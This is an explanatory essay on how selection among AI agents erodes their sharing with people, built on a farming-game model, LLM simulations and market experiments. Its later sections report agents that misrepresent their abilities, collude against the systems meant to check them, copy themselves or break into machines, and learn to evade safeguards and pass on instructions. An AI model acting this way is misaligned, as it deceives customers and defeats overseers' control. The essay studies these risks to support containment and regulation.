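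When enforcers make up 90% of the population, they each invest 0.45 and selfish farms each invest 0.10. At 60%, enforcers invest 0.30 and selfish farms 0.40, so the enforcers decline. If enforcers give away a share s, they must make up more than 1 / (2 − s) of the population to invest more than selfish farms do. That threshold is about 67% when they give away half, as in this example, and 53% when they give away a tenth.

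Altruists that share but trade with anyone can undermine this arrangement. In a population of 60 enforcers, 30 such altruists and 10 selfish farms, the enforcers can trade with 90% of the population and invest 0.45. The altruists can trade with everyone and invest 0.50. The selfish farms can trade only with the altruists and one another, so they invest 0.40. The altruists do best because an enforcer loses a batch of beer whenever it turns away a selfish partner. But each altruist that replaces an enforcer gives the selfish farms another trading partner, and the selfish farms grow fastest once more than half of the population will trade with them.

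Enforcers could also refuse to trade with altruists that don't enforce. But no farm would check whether others apply this new rule, so a farm that drops it would lose nothing. Chassang proves that adding more such rules never solves the problem, because nobody enforces the last rule, and once farms drop it, nobody enforces the rule before it.

*Recursive enforcement* solves this with a rule that refers to itself: reject any partner that doesn't have a rule like this one. A farm that drops any principle, including this one, now loses its trading partners. If 1% of farms drop a principle, the enforcers still invest about 0.495 each, while the deviants can trade only with one another and invest at most 0.01.

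### Small invasions and large shocks

A population is *evolutionarily stable* in the deterministic sense if it returns to its earlier state after a small group of mutants arrives once, assuming the population is so large that luck doesn't matter. Recursive enforcement is stable in this sense, but so is complete selfishness, because a lone enforcer in a selfish population turns everyone away and makes no beer. With gifts of half, the border between the two is again at two thirds, so a population of enforcers moves towards selfishness if a shock makes over a third of them selfish, and a selfish population recovers only if over two thirds of it turns generous.

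*Stochastic stability* takes luck and repeated mutation into account. A state is stochastically stable if a finite population keeps spending a substantial part of its time there as mutations become extremely rare. For N farms, with one replaced at a time, Chassang derives two probabilities:

- One selfish mutant takes over a population of recursive enforcers with probability 1 / (2 − s)^(N − 1).
- One enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N − 1).

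With ten farms and gifts of half, these are about 2.6% and 0.005%. A takeover by an enforcer is 512 times less likely, so the population is selfish about 99.8% of the time, even if mutations in both directions are equally common.

This describes the very long run. With 100 farms, a single selfish mutant has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of taking over, so recursive enforcement could last almost forever if mutations were rare and came one at a time. The main dangers are a large shock, or mutations so frequent that selection can't remove them fast enough.

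### Enforcing only from a position of strength

*Pragmatic enforcement* avoids the weakness that enforcers have when they are few. Pragmatic farms refuse trades and share with people, but only when enough other farms do the same. Chassang uses the thresholds below in a numerical check, and the investment figures follow from his formulas.

| Pragmatic farms in the population | Whom they trade with | What they give people | Average investment, pragmatic and selfish |
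|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Everyone | Nothing | 1 and 1 |
| 50% to 85% | One another | Nothing | 0.70 and 0.30, at 70% |
| Above 85% | One another | Up to half | At least 0.45 and 0.10, at 90% |

The pragmatic farms never grow more slowly than the selfish ones. Chassang proves that, when these are the only two types and mutations are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half of the time.

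The drawback is that people get nothing whenever fewer than 85% of farms are pragmatic, and those who depend on the farms for food can't wait for a majority to form. It would also be hard to tell whether a majority was likely, because below 50% a pragmatic farm acts exactly as a selfish farm does and differs only in its written principles.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang then had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna make the farms' decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. All the farms in a run started with the same *constitution*, a short list of principles in plain English. The altruists' constitution told them to give people at least half of their beer and to avoid rotten seeds, which produce nothing. First-order enforcers were also told to reject any partner that didn't commit to giving at least 40%. Recursive enforcers had one more rule, which was to reject partners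 that weren't selective about their own partners.

Each farm also had to learn which colour of good seed yielded the most. The five colours yielded between one and five units, and the best one differed from farm to farm. A farm's only memory was its constitution, which could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each, so notes about seeds competed for space with commitments to people.

After each round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the ten slots in its constitution from scratch, based only on what had just happened on that farm. Every farm then revised its whole constitution, with instructions to keep what was there, combine principles only if this lost no information, and add what it had learned. Forty farms changed hands each round and took on their new owners' constitutions.

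These are the averages from ten runs with each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | People's share of the beer | Units of beer for people | Units of beer made | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

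No constitution kept people's share near half for all 100 rounds. As a rough comparison, people would have had the same average shares if they had received half of the beer for 28 rounds under altruism, 43 under first-order enforcement, 53 under recursive enforcement and 66 under pragmatic enforcement, then nothing. The real declines were more gradual, and people still received about 6% in the last 20 rounds of the runs that started with altruists, first-order enforcers or recursive enforcers.

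Recursive enforcers stayed generous longer than first-order enforcers, but their generosity then collapsed more steeply. They also refused so many trades that people received hardly any more beer in total. Pragmatic enforcers made about as little beer as recursive enforcers but gave people about a quarter more of it. The four constitutions ranked in the same order when Chassang used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

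### Where the simulations depart from the theory

According to the theory, pragmatic enforcement should have lasted, but it declined too. One reason may be that Chassang wrote a milder version for the language model. In that version, farms gave people 30% even when a partner made no commitment to share, whereas the pragmatic farms in the theory give nothing when they are in a minority. A farm that gives nothing grows 1.43 times as fast as one that gives 30%, if both find a partner. The farms also had to judge the state of the population from the average gift in the previous round, and they dropped most of their trading rules when that average fell below 40%.

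The enforcers promised to give at least 50% but accepted partners that promised only 40%. A farm that gave 40% therefore kept all its trading partners and grew 20% faster than a farm that gave 50%.

The farms did not become purely selfish either. Many constitutions still mentioned people late in the runs, but in weaker or more conditional terms. Farms also kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing, whereas a selfish population in the theory accepts every trade. This combination is bad for both people and farms, because people get little and the farms waste part of their harvest.

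Chassang thinks he was too optimistic in assuming that mutations towards selfishness and generosity are equally common, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it once it is lost.

The rewriting alone could explain a lot of the decline. In any round, the model has a 2.5% chance of overwriting a given principle (25% divided among ten slots). After 100 rounds, only about 8% of family lines would still have the original sentence about sharing, even if sharing were no disadvantage. If farms gave half until they lost that sentence and nothing afterwards, people's share would average about 18%, which is not far above the altruists' 13.9%.

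All three kinds of enforcer did better than 18%, which suggests that refusing to trade protects generosity. But their constitutions also included sharing in more than one rule, so a farm that lost its promise to give half might still have been generous because another rule required it to expect generosity from its partners.

Agents can also lose their principles without competition. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), after a coding agent stored and consulted lessons from its past work, its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked its memory or copied the agent. The benchmark *SEABench* (2026) tests for this kind of drift in agents that update their own instructions and memory.

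### Reading a partner's principles

Enforcement works only if farms can tell who shares, and a written constitution is easy to fake. Suppose a selfish farm copies the enforcers' constitution but gives people nothing. If enforcers detect such impostors with probability d, an impostor invests 1 − d on average in a population of enforcers, while an enforcer that gives away a share s invests 1 − s. The impostors therefore spread unless d is greater than s. This makes modest generosity much easier to defend, since enforcers that give away a tenth need to catch just over a tenth of impostors, while those that give away half must catch more than half.

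Agents may well learn to misrepresent themselves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

Chassang accepts that it would be hard to check whether an agent applies its constitution to each decision, especially if the check exposed a company's trade secrets. He suggests judging partners by their past choices instead. This would catch a farm that promises beer and never delivers it, but it would not help pragmatic farms recognise one another when they are few, because they behave selfishly then.

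The transparency that lets generous farms exclude selfish ones could also help AI systems conspire against people. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs with partial information about each other, such as that both belong to the same model family. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that selection produced. Cooperation in these experiments represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

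However, agents might not have to reveal everything. With the simpler models, Chassang showed farms only a summary of their partners' rules on sharing and trade, and the results were similar. A marketplace could disclose only a summary like this, which would give conspirators less information to use.

Even perfect knowledge of a partner doesn't help a farm if no other farm needs to trade with it, or if it doesn't need to trade itself. A selfish farm that grew both barley and hops could go on making beer even if the others refused to deal with it. Chassang says his form of enforcement cannot succeed if production becomes heavily concentrated. A few companies could supply most of the models without causing this problem, as long as many separate agents still had to trade with one another.

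### Who makes the copies

In the farming game, agents buy farms with beer, and no person has to approve the purchase. Today, an agent that earns a lot of money is copied only if its operator decides to copy it. Pilgrim and colleagues found that such decisions can still produce strong selection.

In each of 25 rounds, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 all received the same arithmetic problem. The copies differed only in their instructions. In two markets, each copy started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. A wrong answer cost 500 in the first market. In the second, mistakes were free, but each token an agent wrote cost 1. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, a third population had no money, and two of its agents were replaced at random each round.

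| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

When only tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed, even though the market did not reward mistakes. Working carefully takes more tokens, so agents with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" stayed in business longer. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy.

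Consideration for people could disappear in the same way if it takes extra tokens or time and customers don't pay for it. But the accuracy market shows that buyers who penalise bad work can get much better work, and buyers could reduce harm to people in the same way if they could detect it. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a more deliberate form of selection. Its researchers searched for good constitutions by scoring simulated societies on productivity, survival and conflict, so which constitutions survived depended on what the researchers chose to score.

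The disagreement about evolving AI is largely about how long people will control which AI systems reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, call this arrangement "breeding" and distinguish it from an "ecosystem", in which people lack that control. They think even breeding can go wrong, because people judge complex systems by their behaviour and can miss rare failures. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a breeder who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

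Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other machines and installed copies there. They say this makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible, though it is not yet a result of evolution. Some people want to build such an ecosystem. *Automaton*, the public page of a software project, advertises an AI that can earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without needing a human.

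Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders got the traits they wanted without knowing anything about genes. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This argument is weaker for agents that compete for customers. If operators copy the agents that sell the most, an agent that successfully deceives buyers will be copied more, whether or not it wants anything.

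Even so, Boudry joins Müller and colleagues in supporting a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, the measure that would do most to keep the farming game from becoming real. They disagree about how urgent the ban is and whether the precautionary principle is a good reason for it. Boudry objects that the principle has done great harm by delaying nuclear power and vaccines.

### When ideas spread instead of agents

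In the farming game, principles spread because the farms that have them spread. Chassang suggests that ideas may spread among current agents without anyone copying the agents that hold them. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents' mistaken belief about the test's scorer spread through messages. There is no sign that any agent copied itself.

Chassang compares this to bacteria, which inherit genes from their parents but also pick up small rings of DNA, called plasmids, from unrelated neighbours. Antibiotic resistance often spreads through plasmids.

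The growth rates calculated above don't apply to ideas that spread this way. An idea can spread even if it makes its holders poorer, as long as they persuade others. That could help people, since a good argument for sharing might convert a selfish farm that would otherwise change only through a lucky mutation. It could also hurt them, because people can control which agents get copied without controlling what the agents tell one another.

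Antibiotic doses too weak to kill bacteria favour the resistant ones. Similarly, an agent that keeps meeting weak safeguards can learn to get around them and leave instructions for other agents. Chassang therefore wants laboratories to contain misbehaving agents early and to find and lock away the files they have written or used. He would also hold back some capable models for monitoring and emergencies, as doctors do with reserve antibiotics, so that other agents can't adapt to them in advance.

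He takes from research on insurgencies the idea that the surrounding population often knows more than any central monitor. No agent in the July incident told a human, but developers could train agents to recognise misconduct by other agents, keep the evidence and report it.

### Telling selection apart from forgetting

Chassang compared different starting constitutions but always let investment decide which farms spread. The most informative addition would be a control that copies farms at random and leaves everything else unchanged, as Pilgrim and colleagues did. If people's share fell just as fast, the cause would be forgetting rather than competition. People could then protect the promise to share by storing it where the farms can't revise it, much as operators today can write instructions that their agents can't edit.

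If the share fell much more slowly under random copying, competition would be the main cause of the decline. Protecting the text would still help, because selection can't favor farms without the principle while every farm has it. But a single farm without the principle could start the seven-generation takeover described earlier, so every farm would need the protection.

A further set of runs could simulate people regaining some control. When everyone trades, a selfish farm wins new farms at twice the rate of one that gives away half. If people blocked half of the selfish farms' acquisitions, they would remove that advantage. People might therefore need only partial control over copying, enough to offset the disadvantage of giving, and they would need less if they asked for a smaller share.

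Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess how far a whole deployed system can evolve, not just the model inside it. Regulators could start by measuring three things: how often agents start copies without human approval, how much of the original agent's instructions the copies inherit, and how strongly the number of copies depends on the agent's earnings. If all three are low, the farming game is a poor guide to that system.

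Operators' records could show whether competition is eroding AI agents' care for people. Regulators would compare the instructions of successful and unsuccessful agents, and check which sentences remain after operators copy and edit them. If sentences that protect outsiders disappear at the same rate from both groups, the likely cause is careless editing. If agents without those sentences are consistently copied more, competition is selecting against care for people, even if every agent still passes its safety tests.
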